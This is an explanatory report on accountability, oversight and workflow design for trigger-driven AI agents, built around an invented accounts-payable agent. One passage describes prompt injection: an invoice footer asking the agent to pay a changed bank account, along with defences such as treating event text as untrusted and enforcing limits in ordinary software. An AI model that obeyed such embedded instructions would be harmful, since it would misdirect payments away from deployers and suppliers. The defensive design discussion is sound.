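# Accountability and workflow design for trigger-driven AI agents

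## What a trigger-driven agent is and how it differs from an assistant

A trigger-driven agent is an AI system that starts work when an event, schedule or condition sets it off, without a person asking each time. For example, it might start when an invoice arrives or at 3 a.m., and work towards a result while the people it serves are asleep or busy. It uses a language model with access to tools, which are software functions that let the model read a mailbox, search a database or order a payment. An assistant, by contrast, answers or acts when a person asks and leaves the decision to that person.

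Companies already sell such agents. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lets customers save a prompt and have it triggered by a schedule, a call from other software or an event in a code repository. For example, a monitoring program that detects a spike in errors can start a run in which the agent proposes a fix. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, the trigger can be a new file, a finished task or the passing of ten minutes, according to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*.

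Northmoor Furniture, an invented company, buys timber from a small supplier, Eskdale Timber, and uses an accounts-payable agent to help pay its bills. Tallyworks, the software firm that built the agent, is the developer. Northmoor is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent for its own purposes. Priya Nair, who heads accounts payable at Northmoor, is the named owner, the person Northmoor has recorded as answerable for the agent. Eskdale sends invoices and expects payment, and may not know that an agent reads them.

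Microsoft sells a similar agent, described in its *Payables Agent overview*. It monitors a mailbox, extracts the figures from a PDF invoice, identifies the vendor and drafts a purchase invoice. If it cannot identify the vendor with confidence, it asks a human supervisor for help. The preview version does not match invoices to purchase orders, and Microsoft notes that it posts no documents to the accounts. Northmoor's agent, by contrast, does the matching and then schedules the payment.

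### One run, step by step

A run is everything the agent does between one trigger and the moment it stops. Suppose Eskdale emails an invoice for £8,400 at 2:40 on a Tuesday morning in June.

Ordinary software usually detects the trigger before the model runs. Microsoft's payables product uses a dispatcher, a scheduled background program that checks the mailbox and hands over the attachments. The model then receives a payload, a message containing the facts of the event. In Copilot Studio, the builder can also put instructions in the payload, so data and instructions may arrive in the same text. Anthropic separates them more by labeling any text that comes with a software call as untrusted data, which the model is supposed to act on only if the saved prompt says so. This matters for invoices because whoever writes the invoice writes part of what the model reads.

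Next the agent loads its instructions and any memory it keeps. Some of the instructions come from the developer and some from the deployer. In the payables product, Microsoft sets the general instructions in the agent's code, where customers cannot see them, while the customer chooses the mailbox, the permissions and the steps to include. Some agents begin every run with no memory of earlier ones. On Anthropic's service, for example, two updates to the same piece of code start two independent sessions. Other agents carry notes forward, such as Northmoor's, which keeps notes on each supplier. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents with memory and argues that memory changes the safety problem. When an agent resets after each task, its designer can mostly ask whether the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorised. An agent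 with memory adds the risk that an old note will steer or authorise an action long after the circumstances behind it have changed.

The model then plans to read the PDF, find the purchase order, compare quantities and prices, check that the goods arrived, and schedule the payment. Nobody has programmed this sequence in advance, but at least in Copilot Studio, the agent can choose only from actions that its builder has already defined.

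Each step that reads or changes something outside the model is a tool call. The model reads the output of each call and may revise the plan. Eskdale's invoice and the order both list 40 boards, and the warehouse has booked in 40. The last call produces the result, a payment of £8,400 scheduled to leave Northmoor's account on the 30th.

The run also leaves a record. Microsoft's payables agent acts under its own user ID, and a timeline shows which steps were taken by the agent and which by people. Scheduled tasks on Anthropic's service act through their owner's linked accounts, so a message or code change appears under that person's name. Anthropic marks a run as succeeded if the session ended without a reported failure, but warns customers that this does not mean the work got done, which they have to check in the transcript. After the run, the agent stops and the dispatcher keeps checking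 the mailbox.

### The same job with an assistant

Nair could handle the invoice with an assistant instead. She would paste it into a chat window, ask whether it matches the order, read the answer and schedule the payment herself. The underlying model might be the same as the agent's.

The first difference is who starts the work. Nair starts the assistant, whereas an email from Eskdale starts the agent. An outsider can therefore trigger a run without having any say over what the agent may do or intending to direct it.

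The two also differ in whether a person is present. Nair reads the assistant's answer before any money moves. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026), an interview study of 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management, found the same arrangement among the clinicians, who took suggestions from diagnostic software but kept the final decision and the accountability for it. At 2:40 a.m., nobody at Northmoor is reading the agent's output. Microsoft tells builders of autonomous agents to set up every action so that it needs no user input, and on Anthropic's service a second model usually allows or blocks the actions that would otherwise wait for a person. The owner of an Anthropic task can later open a finished run, review it and continue the conversation, and from that point she is using an assistant.

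An agent's permission also lasts longer than an assistant's. Nair's request to the assistant covers one invoice and ends when the assistant answers. The agent has standing authority, which is permission that someone gives in advance for a class of actions. In January, Nair authorised it to pay any invoice that matches an order and is under £10,000, and the agent uses that permission in June. Anthropic limits this kind of permission, because a saved prompt proves only that an authorised session stored it earlier and cannot count as consent to something that comes up during the run.

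Finally, an assistant is given a task, such as "compare these two documents", while an agent is given a result to achieve. At Northmoor, that result is that payment for every valid invoice goes out by its due date. People sometimes say the agent owns the outcome, but this is a way of organising the work and transfers no legal responsibility. It does affect which errors a check can catch. Nair can judge a comparison by reading it, but she will probably judge a month of payments by the totals, which can look right even when they include a wrong invoice.

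### Five levels of autonomy

How much a person takes part in an agent's work is a design choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user, and separates it from capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has much less autonomy than an agent that has only a calculator but runs unattended in the background. The paper bases its five levels of autonomy on the role left to the user.

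| Level | Person's role | What the person can do | The invoice job at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request | Nair processes the invoice and asks for a summary |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | Nair checks the prices while the agent looks for the order |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences, but may be unable to take over directly | The agent leads and asks Nair how she wants part-deliveries treated |
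| 4 | Approver | Clears blockers and signs off consequential actions | The agent prepares the payment and Nair approves it |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can use an emergency off-switch | The agent pays, and Nair can look at the log |

On paper, Northmoor's agent is at level 4. It escalates, meaning it hands the case to a person under a stated rule, when an invoice does not match its order, a supplier's bank details change, or the sum reaches £10,000. Eskdale's invoice meets none of these conditions, so the run goes from email to payment with Nair as an observer at most. Since most invoices are routine, most runs look like level 5.

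Products on the market show a similar split. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the scale to 30 prominent agents, using public documentation without testing the products. Chat assistants sat at levels 1 to 3. On business platforms, people configure the agent themselves, often with AI help at level 1 or 2. The finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5 once an email or a database change triggers it, with nobody involved during the work. The index lists six such products. It also describes Breeze, an agent builder from the software company HubSpot, where actions require approval by default but agents with automatic triggers can run in the background without it. A single level for a whole product hides the difference between setup and operation, so it is more useful to rate each agent as configured.

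The scale's definition of a user also fits triggers imperfectly. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. Taken literally, that makes Eskdale the user of Northmoor's agent, or perhaps the mailbox dispatcher, and neither can approve or stop anything. The levels work here only if "user" means the people at Northmoor who hold the controls. Even then, level 5 means only that someone could look at the log, not that anyone does. Companies are adopting the scale nevertheless. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating agents that firms build for internal use, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls as the level rises.

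### Causing harm, answering for it and paying for it

Suppose Eskdale sent one invoice twice by mistake in February. A clerk cancelled the second copy, and the agent saved a note that Eskdale repeats invoices and that the second should be closed. In June, two days after the delivery that the agent paid for correctly, Eskdale delivers another 40 boards against a new order and bills £8,400 again. The agent follows its note and closes the new invoice as a duplicate. The run ends without an error, and Eskdale pays overdraft interest until someone there phones in August.

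The agent's run caused the loss in the sense that the invoice would have gone through without it. The February mix-up contributed. Whether something caused harm is a question of fact, and the cause can be a machine or a storm as well as a person.

Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and bear its consequences, legal or otherwise. Lee and colleagues distinguish it from authority, which belongs to whoever issues the decision. The accountable person is whoever must justify that decision or bear its consequences. Nair did nothing on the day in question, but she still has to explain the missing payment to her finance director and to Eskdale because company records list the agent as hers.

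Liability is narrower than accountability. It is a legal duty to compensate for harm. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on AI agents, describes two routes to it in tort law, the branch of law that lets an injured party claim even without a contract. Under negligence, a party pays if it failed to take reasonable care against a harm it could have foreseen. Under strict liability, a party can owe compensation even if it behaved reasonably. Proving either gets harder when a model's maker, a product developer and a deployer have all contributed to the system. Accountability and liability can also fall on different parties. Nair could be fully accountable without owing Eskdale anything, while Tallyworks could owe Eskdale compensation although nobody at Tallyworks has heard of it.

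### The responsibility gap

Philosophers raised this difficulty before language models existed. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the premise that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could sufficiently control, which requires that they knew the relevant facts and could choose among alternatives. Ordinary machines meet this condition because the operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do. The operator is therefore responsible when the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not.

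A machine that keeps learning after delivery disrupts this division. Matthias imagines an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, which costs a good deal of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own parameters since installation. Matthias concludes that nobody can justly be held responsible, because no person both foresaw and controlled what the system did. He considers it unrealistic to give up such machines, so society is left with a gap in responsibility that its traditional concepts cannot bridge.

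Northmoor's agent fits the argument only in part. Its model does not learn on the job; only its memory changes. The notes in that memory are in plain English, and they resemble the rule-based programs that worried Matthias least, because people could inspect and correct them. Nair could have read the line about Eskdale, but she could not have predicted how the model would weigh it against a new order and a second delivery.

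Responsibility is harder to assign when no person is present at the moment of action. When someone uses an assistant, the person who clicks is at least a candidate for responsibility, however little she understood. A trigger-driven run has no such candidate. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) leaves open whether responsibility should lie with the agent's owner, the user who triggered it or the organisation that deployed it. In Northmoor's case, the triggering party is also the victim. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers a more extreme possibility, an AI system with no identifiable human owner. Northmoor's agent is far from that case, since its developer, deployer and named owner are all easy to find, but none of them was present when it acted.

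Faults also take longer to discover when no one is present as the agent acts. Matthias remarked that autonomous agents act outside their creator's "observation horizon", so a fault may be found only much later. In the Eskdale case it took two months, during which the agent could have closed more invoices based on the same note.

Having a person watch over the agent is a poor solution, since the agent was meant to free that person. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, accept this but deny that it leaves a responsibility gap. They argue that delegating means giving up control of each act, so any theory that requires such control will produce a gap "by construction". They ask instead whether the person who set the agent to work gave it adequate rules, priorities and conditions for escalation, and whether she inspected its work as closely as the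 risks required. If harm results, she must answer for it by giving her reasons, whether or not she was at fault, and whether she should be blamed is a separate question.

This seems right as an account of accountability. Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, and his control condition is most convincing as an objection to blame. A duty to explain can come with a role, and strict liability shows that a duty to pay can exist without fault. But the account places a heavy burden on Nair. She should have told the agent what to do with identical invoices and read its supplier notes now and then. She also wrote only part of its instructions, and if Tallyworks hides the rest in code, as Microsoft does, she is answering for rules she has never seen in full. Baum and colleagues reply that the developer has its own duty to supply a system that people can oversee, and that a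 deployer who cannot get one should hold off on deployment.

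## Whether calling it a tool, an employee or an agent changes who is blamed

Companies describe similar software as a tool, an assistant, an agent or an employee. Northmoor could record its accounts-payable agent as a software licence, or give it a name, a job title and a box under Priya Nair on the organisation chart. The agent would wrongly close Eskdale's invoice either way, but the description could change how closely Nair checks the agent's work, or whom her colleagues blame for the missing payment.

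*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Boston University and Boston Consulting Group's research institute, reports the most direct test. Across all the managers in the experiment, attributing a document to an "AI employee" instead of an "AI tool" had no statistically significant effect on how well they caught errors, how often they asked for further review or whom they held accountable. The label had an effect only among managers whose firms already list AI agents on their organisation charts.

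### Identical documents under three labels

The researchers first surveyed 1,261 private-sector managers, directors and executives in human resources (HR) and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart. The practice was most common in large firms and in technology and finance. To illustrate it, the paper describes an imaginary accounts-payable agent called Heath Ledger, which has a job description and monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to orders and can schedule routine invoices for the next payment run by itself. Unlike Northmoor's agent, it needs a manager's sign-off before any money leaves the company.

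About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers returned for the experiment, and the researchers kept the 813 who passed an attention check. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. HR managers read job descriptions and finance managers read budgets. The researchers randomly assigned each manager to be told that the drafts came from an AI tool the manager had used, from an AI employee named ALEX-3, or from a human employee named Alex. The documents were the same in all three groups.

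The main measure of error detection was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a manager's flags that marked real errors, and recall is the share of planted errors that the manager flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A manager who flags everything has high recall but low precision, so indiscriminate flagging lowers the score, as do missed errors. The researchers had scores for 713 managers.

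They also asked whether each manager wanted someone else to review the documents. Nearly everyone said yes when requesting a review carried no penalty, so the researchers asked again with reward tickets at stake. A manager who requested a review gained three tickets if she had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if she had caught more than half. Finally, each manager divided 100 points of accountability among herself, her team, the company's leadership, the AI system and anyone else.

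| Outcome | All managers: "AI tool" | All managers: change with "AI employee" | Firms with agents on a chart: "AI tool" | Firms with agents on a chart: change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error detection (F1, out of 100) | 48 | −0.3 | 44 | −7 |
| Requested further review, with stakes | 46% | +2 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Accountability placed on the manager | 59 points | −1.5 | 51 points | −9 |
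| Accountability placed on the AI system | 14 points | +3 | 19 points | +8 |

Across all managers, the AI-employee label probably did not change average error detection by more than about 4 points in either direction, given the standard error of 1.9 points. It also made no significant difference to how confident managers felt signing off the documents.

Managers did not review very well under any label. Those told that the AI system was a tool caught only about 41% of the planted errors, and they still placed 14 points of accountability on the system. When managers believed a human had written the drafts, they kept about 56 points for themselves and gave about a third to their team. So on average, the blame managers placed on the AI system would mostly have gone to human colleagues otherwise, and the managers' own share hardly changed.

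### Firms that already put agents on the chart

Among managers whose firms list AI agents on an org chart, calling the AI an employee instead of a tool lowered error detection by 7 points (16%) and raised requests for further review by 22 points (44%). These managers also assigned about 9 points less accountability to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI. The human-employee label did not produce this pattern, so the word "employee" alone does not explain it.

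Wiles and colleagues think the label matters only where people find it credible. A manager who has never seen software on an organisation chart may treat "AI employee" as a figure of speech, but one whose firm lists agents there may read an agent's draft as a subordinate's work and expect the subordinate to answer for mistakes. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, an HR trade article, Wiles compares this to naming a spreadsheet Steve and eventually believing that Steve made the mistake. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, an article for an MIT research group, Krass reports that one manager told the researchers about an agent called Kevin. When something goes wrong at that company, people ask why Kevin made a mistake.

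Matthew Kropp, who co-wrote the paper, told Fortune (2026) that a company cannot hire or fire AI or give it a performance review, so a person has to be responsible for the process. The paper uses the term "accountability wedge" for the gap between the party that people feel is responsible and the parties who can face consequences.

### How much weight the subgroup can bear

Because the researchers assigned the labels at random, comparing them within the subgroup is still a fair test, but the subgroup is small. If it was 23% of the 813 managers, it had roughly 190 people, or about 60 per label. The team had planned for about 260 per label, according to the trial registration, Bedard's *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026).

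The estimates are imprecise. The label's effect on error detection differed by 8.4 points between firms with and without agents on an organization chart, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point to 16. The evidence is weaker for accountability, where the differences are significant only at the 10% level, and strongest for requests for further review, where they are significant at the 1% level.

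The reason these managers responded differently is also unclear, because the researchers did not decide which firms put agents on their charts. They checked whether daily AI use, working in the technology industry or firm size explained the pattern, and none did. They did not report checking seniority, although 43% of the managers at firms with agents on a chart were below director level, compared with 30% elsewhere.

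It is also unclear whether the researchers chose this subgroup before they saw the data. The public registration, filed in January 2026, lists error detection and requests for further review among its outcomes but does not mention accountability or organisation charts, and the full analysis plan is not public. If the researchers found the pattern by searching through many subgroups, it is much weaker evidence than if they had predicted it.

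The descriptions also differed in more than the label. Managers in the tool group read that they had "recently started using" the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. Some managers may have checked less because ALEX-3 seemed to have a track record. The human Alex had also been there for six months and got no such leniency. This counts against the explanation but does not rule it out, since people may judge the track records of software and humans differently.

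The rise in requests for further review also has more than one possible explanation. Wiles told HCAMag that these managers were "kicking it down the road", but some may have realised that they had done a poor job. The reward tickets made a request the right choice for anyone who had caught fewer than half the errors, which was most managers. In the subgroup, the AI-employee label raised the share of managers whose choice matched their performance by roughly 17 points. For a manager who has reviewed poorly, asking for help is better than signing off, provided that the second reviewer reads the documents.

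The subgroup result is a good reason for a company that lists agents on its org chart to test its own reviewers, perhaps by planting errors in the work they check. It does not show that calling AI an employee makes managers in general less careful.

### How the finding changed in retelling

The draft is dated March 2026 and marked "preliminary". HCAMag describes a version published in July with a new subtitle, "Evidence on Delegation and Oversight". HCAMag reports the same 16% and correctly limits the finding to firms with agents on their charts.

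Other summaries leave out that limit. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a notice about a Harvard Business Review article by members of the research team, reports 18% fewer errors from a study of more than 1,200 managers. A second notice, BCG's *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026), repeats the figure. A reader would probably conclude that the label affected 1,200 people, but that is the size of the survey. The effect came from a fraction of the 813 people in the experiment. The 18% may refer to recall alone, which fell about 7 points from 37% in the subgroup, a relative drop of 19%.

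*The New Excuse*, by the consultancy Korn Ferry, also omits that the figure applies only to a subgroup, and it reports 23% of managers as 23% of firms. Several of those managers could work at the same company, and large companies employ more managers, so the share of firms could be far from 23%.

Krass reports that the overall differences were insignificant, but also says that managers checked most carefully when they thought a human had done the work. In the full sample, scores under the human and tool labels were almost identical. Krass also lists damage to professional identity and trust among the experiment's results, but that finding comes from correlations in the survey, where managers whose leaders called AI a teammate reported more insecurity. Those leaders may differ from others in many ways. In the experiment, the AI-employee label had no detectable effect on worries about job security.

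### The dispute over "autonomous decision makers"

The words "agent" and "autonomous" have drawn a similar objection. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG asked an international panel of AI experts whether "responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail". SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), a blog post, reports that 72% agreed or strongly agreed.

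One panellist, Amit Shah, chief executive of the AI company Instalily.ai, called the phrase "autonomous decision maker" a "governance fiction" that permits "blame laundering with better vocabulary". SmarterArticles explains his argument this way: a machine cannot bear moral responsibility, so people must. A company that says "the agent decided" directs attention to something that cannot be punished and away from whoever built it, bought it or set its limits. The post adds that naming one human owner can also launder blame if that owner is an employee who had little power to stop the system.

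The vote measures expert opinion, and nobody has tested whether such governance fails. The statement also conflates making decisions without a person with being able to answer for them. Northmoor's agent does decide whether to pay an invoice at 2:40 a.m., in the ordinary sense that it picks one action over another and nobody intervenes. A company that refused to describe it this way might not build the limits and alarms that such software needs. One can therefore reject the panel's statement, because governance must plan for software that acts alone, and still agree with Shah that only people can answer for the result.

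A year earlier, in November 2025, the same two organisations had used looser language. BCG (2025) presented their joint research under a heading about agentic AI blurring the line between tool and teammate. BCG reports that 69% of the executives surveyed thought companies need new ways of managing to hold agentic AI "accountable for its decisions and actions". That wording makes the AI the party to hold accountable, which Shah objects to, though the executives may only have meant that their current controls were inadequate.

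Some management writers recommend thinking of agents as employees. In *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, published in Harvard Business Review two months before the article by Kropp and his colleagues, Fuller (2026) argues that leaders should treat agents less like new technology and more like staff. Fuller recommends giving agents defined roles, clear boundaries and regular evaluation, while people remain responsible for oversight and risk. Wiles and colleagues recommend much the same controls, including an accountable human for each agent and minimum standards of review for important decisions.

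The disagreement is mainly about whether the word "employee" helps. Fuller expects the approach to make an agent's contribution easier to understand and to improve adoption. In the experiment, the label had no detectable effect on managers' desire to adopt AI, but about 90% already wanted to, which left little room for an increase. A company can write a precise job description for an agent without giving it a human name, and that seems safer on the present evidence.

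### When an "assistant" acts without anyone checking

Avoiding the word "employee" does not make an agent safe. The word "assistant", for example, suggests that a person makes the final decision, but a product can keep that label after this is no longer true.

Suppose Tallyworks had sold Northmoor's agent as "Payables Assistant". In its first year the agent only drafted payments, and Nair approved each one. In January she let it pay matching invoices under £10,000 by itself. If the name stayed the same, Northmoor's finance director could see "assistant" on a list of software and reasonably assume that Nair still approves every payment.

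A company can get into this position when an agent does well in a narrow job and is given more autonomy or new capabilities, because the upgrade may not trigger a full review (BCG, 2025). In the 2025 survey, 10% of organisations had handed decision-making powers to AI, and respondents expected this to reach 35% within three years. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that by November 2026, more than half of 3,600 decision-makers in another survey said their AI could act on its own, and 87% pointed to a gap in approval and control. The two surveys asked different questions of different people, so they do not measure a trend, and neither shows that misleading names caused the gap.

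Wiles and colleagues asked managers how much authority a system like the one in their experiment should have. In the tool group, about 43% would have let it make at least some decisions without human intervention, and the share was not significantly different in the AI-employee group. The study did not test the word "assistant", but a modest label like "tool" evidently does not stop managers from giving software the power to act.

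An accurate label does not guarantee that people will check the system's work either. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who check less because checking takes effort, without any bias or confusion about what the system is. Nair might know exactly what her agent does and still stop checking its payments after a few hundred correct ones.

The experiment also did not test unreviewed work, because a person reviewed the documents under every label. Those reviewers missed more than half of the errors, and in one subgroup the AI-employee label made them somewhat worse at catching errors. Northmoor's finance director needs to know whether anyone reviews the payments, and would learn more about that from an entry that read "pays matched invoices under £10,000 without approval" than from any of the labels.

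## Triggers and standing authority: how a workflow lets an agent act unasked

An entry such as "pays matched invoices under £10,000 without approval" states what Northmoor's agent may do, but not what triggers it. Whoever builds the workflow has to decide both before the first run. A mistake in either can go unnoticed for months, because nobody is watching for runs that should not have started or for missed ones.

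### What can start a run

A condition can also start a run, as a schedule or an event can. The condition is met when a measurement crosses a threshold, for example when an invoice is still unpaid five days before it is due. Another program has to keep taking that measurement, so in practice a call from monitoring software often starts the agent.

Current products mix these types of trigger. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) announced a feature, now called scheduled tasks, that lets one task have several triggers. A code-review task can run every night, after each software release and whenever someone proposes a change. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes agents that start on a schedule or when an internal system, such as a support tool, calls them. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft counts every message a trigger sends to an agent towards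 the customer's bill, so a frequent schedule costs money even when the agent has nothing to do.

Scheduled runs usually fail for mundane reasons. Anthropic warns that a run set for exactly 9:00 can start several minutes late, and it treats custom schedules with no stated time zone as UTC. If a British company sets such a task for 3 a.m. in January, it will run at 4 a.m. local time from the end of March and would miss a 3:30 a.m. bank cut-off.

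### Filters, duplicates and lost events

A filter is a rule that ordinary software applies before the model receives any input. Because no model interprets the rule, a cleverly worded email cannot get past it by persuasion. Anthropic offers filters on pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase), and a run starts only if every condition matches. One of its suggested filters allows a run only after a maintainer has added the label "needs-backport", so the trigger is in effect a person's decision.

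Filters can also keep out too much. One of Anthropic's matching options tests the whole title of a pull request, so a filter for "hotfix" won't start a run for one titled "hotfix for login page". A loose filter lets in too much, and Microsoft's training material advises builders to narrow the events that can activate a trigger. Northmoor might accept only emails with a PDF attached from an address in its supplier file. That would block strangers' emails but not those from someone who has broken into Eskdale's mailbox.

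The same event can arrive twice. A supplier might resend an unpaid invoice as a reminder, or a dispatcher might crash halfway through and hand over the same email again. Two runs start, perhaps seconds apart, and each finds the invoice unpaid and schedules a payment of £8,400. The usual defence is for the payment system to build a key from the supplier's identity and the invoice number, and to refuse any second payment with the same key.

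The choice of key matters because a check on the invoice number would have shown that the Eskdale invoice the agent closed in June was a new bill. Ordinary software is better suited to such exact comparisons than a model's memory.

Events can also disappear. If the owner's connection to the code host GitHub lapses, Anthropic's scheduled tasks skip their runs for up to 72 hours and then turn off. When GitHub events exceed an hourly cap, Anthropic drops the excess instead of queuing it. A dropped event produces no run, so there is no transcript to check. The remedy is a regular sweep. In one of Anthropic's examples, a nightly task reads every issue opened since the last run, so the next night's run can pick up anything missed. Northmoor could keep its email trigger and add a nightly comparison of the mailbox with the ledger. The sweep would sometimes find invoices that another run was already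 handling, which is another reason to have the key.

### Runs that start other runs

One run's output can trigger another run. Anthropic suggests a task that watches one software library, copies each merged change to a sister library and opens a matching pull request there. A second task, set to review every new pull request, could then review that one. The chain can't restart on its own, because copying begins only after someone merges a change in the original library. If a company let an agent do the merging and set up copying in both directions, agents could keep copying changes back and forth between the two libraries.

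Northmoor could create a loop by accident. Suppose the agent emails Eskdale to ask for a missing order number. Eskdale's out-of-office reply arrives in the mailbox and triggers another run, in which the agent asks again. Ignoring automatic replies would break this loop. A counter included in each message would stop other loops by halting the chain after a few steps.

Anthropic also limits how many runs can start in an hour, and it rejects schedules more frequent than hourly. These limits restrict how many runs a loop can start, but they apply equally to legitimate runs. Runaway GitHub events could use up the hourly cap and cause Anthropic to drop genuine ones.

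For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten practitioners and experts in AI governance. Some feared agents "tasking themselves indefinitely" with no human owner to stop them. Others worried that a company's agent could talk to a supplier's agent, which has access to further agents that nobody authorised. The interviews don't measure how often either happens.

### When the event's text contradicts the owner

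The event that triggers an agent comes with text that may conflict with the owner's instructions. Anthropic gives the saved prompt priority by labelling text from software calls as untrusted, partly because anyone who holds the task's access token can send it.

The owner has to loosen this protection to get any work done. A prompt such as "investigate the alert described in the payload" tells the model to rely on the payload, and the model must then judge which sentences describe the alert and which are meant to direct it. Northmoor's agent has the same difficulty with an invoice whose footer reads "Our bank details have changed, please pay the account below," which could come from a fraudster or from a supplier that has changed banks.

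*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) argues that plain-language instructions are too imprecise and too open to manipulation to serve as the only limit on an agent. It proposes that ordinary software enforce the limits that matter, so that a tricked agent can do little harm. For Northmoor, this means the invoice may supply facts, such as the amount and the order number, but no permissions. The payment system takes the bank account from the supplier file and the £10,000 limit from its own settings. Even if the footer fooled the model, the money would still go to Eskdale's old account.

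### Whose access the agent uses

Software uses a credential to access other software, often a token, which is a string of characters that works like a key. The simplest way to give an agent access is to lend it a person's credentials, and several products have done this by default. In Copilot Studio, event triggers could use only the credentials of the agent's author, and Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* notes that authors see a warning about this before they publish. Other people who use the agent may then reach data through the author's access. A Microsoft notice reposted by itelio, an IT services company, announced a preview from 30 July 2026 in which triggers can run on the end user's credentials instead. Even then, the agent may get more access than the job needs.

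If Nair had built Northmoor's agent on her own login, it could do whatever she can, including paying invoices above £10,000 and editing suppliers' bank details. One of Elsayed and Jones's interviewees described the same problem in healthcare. Someone with access to patient records builds an agent and shares it with a colleague without access, who can then read the records through the agent. By default, Anthropic's scheduled tasks can use every service the owner has connected, and the owner has to remove the ones the task does not need. A rule that protects part of a codebase also will not stop the agent if the owner's access can bypass it.

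If the agent has its own credential, like the user ID that Microsoft gives its payables agent, Northmoor can narrow or cancel the agent's access without changing Nair's. A separate credential also allows segregation of duties, the accountants' rule that no one person should control a whole transaction. *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, recommends the rule for agents too, so an agent that pays suppliers should not be able to add new ones.

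South and colleagues distinguish two ways of narrowing an agent's access. Task scoping lists what the agent may do, such as "pay invoices that match an order". Resource scoping lists what it may read or change, such as the purchase orders and the payments ledger. They recommend building on resource scoping, because folders and databases are discrete and ordinary software can allow or refuse access to them, whereas a task is hard to define exactly. The owner would describe the limits in plain English, a model would turn them into formal rules, and the owner would check the rules before they took effect. They acknowledge that the owner may miss a translation error, especially in a long policy, and they leave tests of the translation to future work.

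Resource scoping also leaves a gap at Northmoor, because the agent needs to change ledger entries to do its job, and the same access allowed it to close Eskdale's invoice.

### A credential that records who delegated what

An ordinary token works for whoever holds it. The bank receiving a payment order at 2:40 a.m. cannot tell from the token whether a person or an agent sent the order, or who authorized it. South and colleagues propose authenticated delegation, which would let an outside service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent acts for, and that this person has allowed the action. They build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people sign in to one service with an account from another. OAuth suits trigger-driven agents because its designers wanted access to continue while the user is offline.

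At Northmoor the scheme would work as follows.

1. Nair signs in to the company's identity provider, the service that confirms who people are, and receives an ID token.
2. She registers the agent and receives a second token that identifies it. This token can also describe the agent's limitations, for example that it cannot read handwriting.
3. She signs a third, the delegation token. It refers to the other two and states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a service can check whether she has withdrawn it.
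4. The agent presents the tokens to the payment service, which checks the signature, the dates and the scope before it acts. If anyone had raised the limit from £10,000 to £100,000, the signature would no longer match.

Standing authority can outlast the conditions it was granted under, and an expiry date limits that risk. Nair gave her permission in January, and by June the suppliers, the prices and the agent's notes had all changed. If the token expired every quarter, she would have to sign again. That would give her a chance to check whether the limits still made sense, though she might renew it without checking.

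The scheme can also carry limits from one agent to another. In an example from South and colleagues, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data and passes on its own restrictions. The accounting agent replies with a precise version of them, such as read-only access to two columns of the 2025 transactions. The user or the first agent approves this version, and the system logs it. This would narrow the borrowed access that worried Elsayed and Jones's interviewees, if every agent in the chain took part.

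South and colleagues present a design but report no trial of it. They acknowledge that users may have to sign in separately for every service, that the identity provider could track where an agent goes, and that an outside party must sometimes enforce the limits. Researchers are still working on the problem, and *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes another authorisation framework for delegation and scope. A valid delegation also proves only that the agent had permission, and the agent was fully authorised to close Eskdale's invoice even though closing it was a mistake.

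### How much can leave before anyone looks

Limits on money are easier to enforce than limits on judgement. South and colleagues use the example of an agent that books flights. The user could give the agent a card number and tell it to keep to a budget, but the budget holds only if the agent follows the instruction. It is safer to store the card with the booking service and have the service reject any charge above the limit.

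A company can work out in advance how much such limits leave exposed. The following figures are an illustration and describe no real company. Suppose Northmoor's American subsidiary uses a copy of the agent, which may pay up to $5,000 per invoice. The subsidiary receives 40 invoices a day, and someone checks the payments every five working days. The most that can leave before a check is

exposure = limit per invoice × invoices per day × working days between checks

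= $5,000 × 40 × 5 = $1,000,000

A daily cap on total payments replaces the first two terms. With a cap of $20,000, the exposure is $20,000 × 5 = $100,000.

| Limits | Check every five working days | Check every working day |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 per invoice, 40 invoices a day | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |
| The same, with a $20,000 daily cap | $100,000 | $20,000 |

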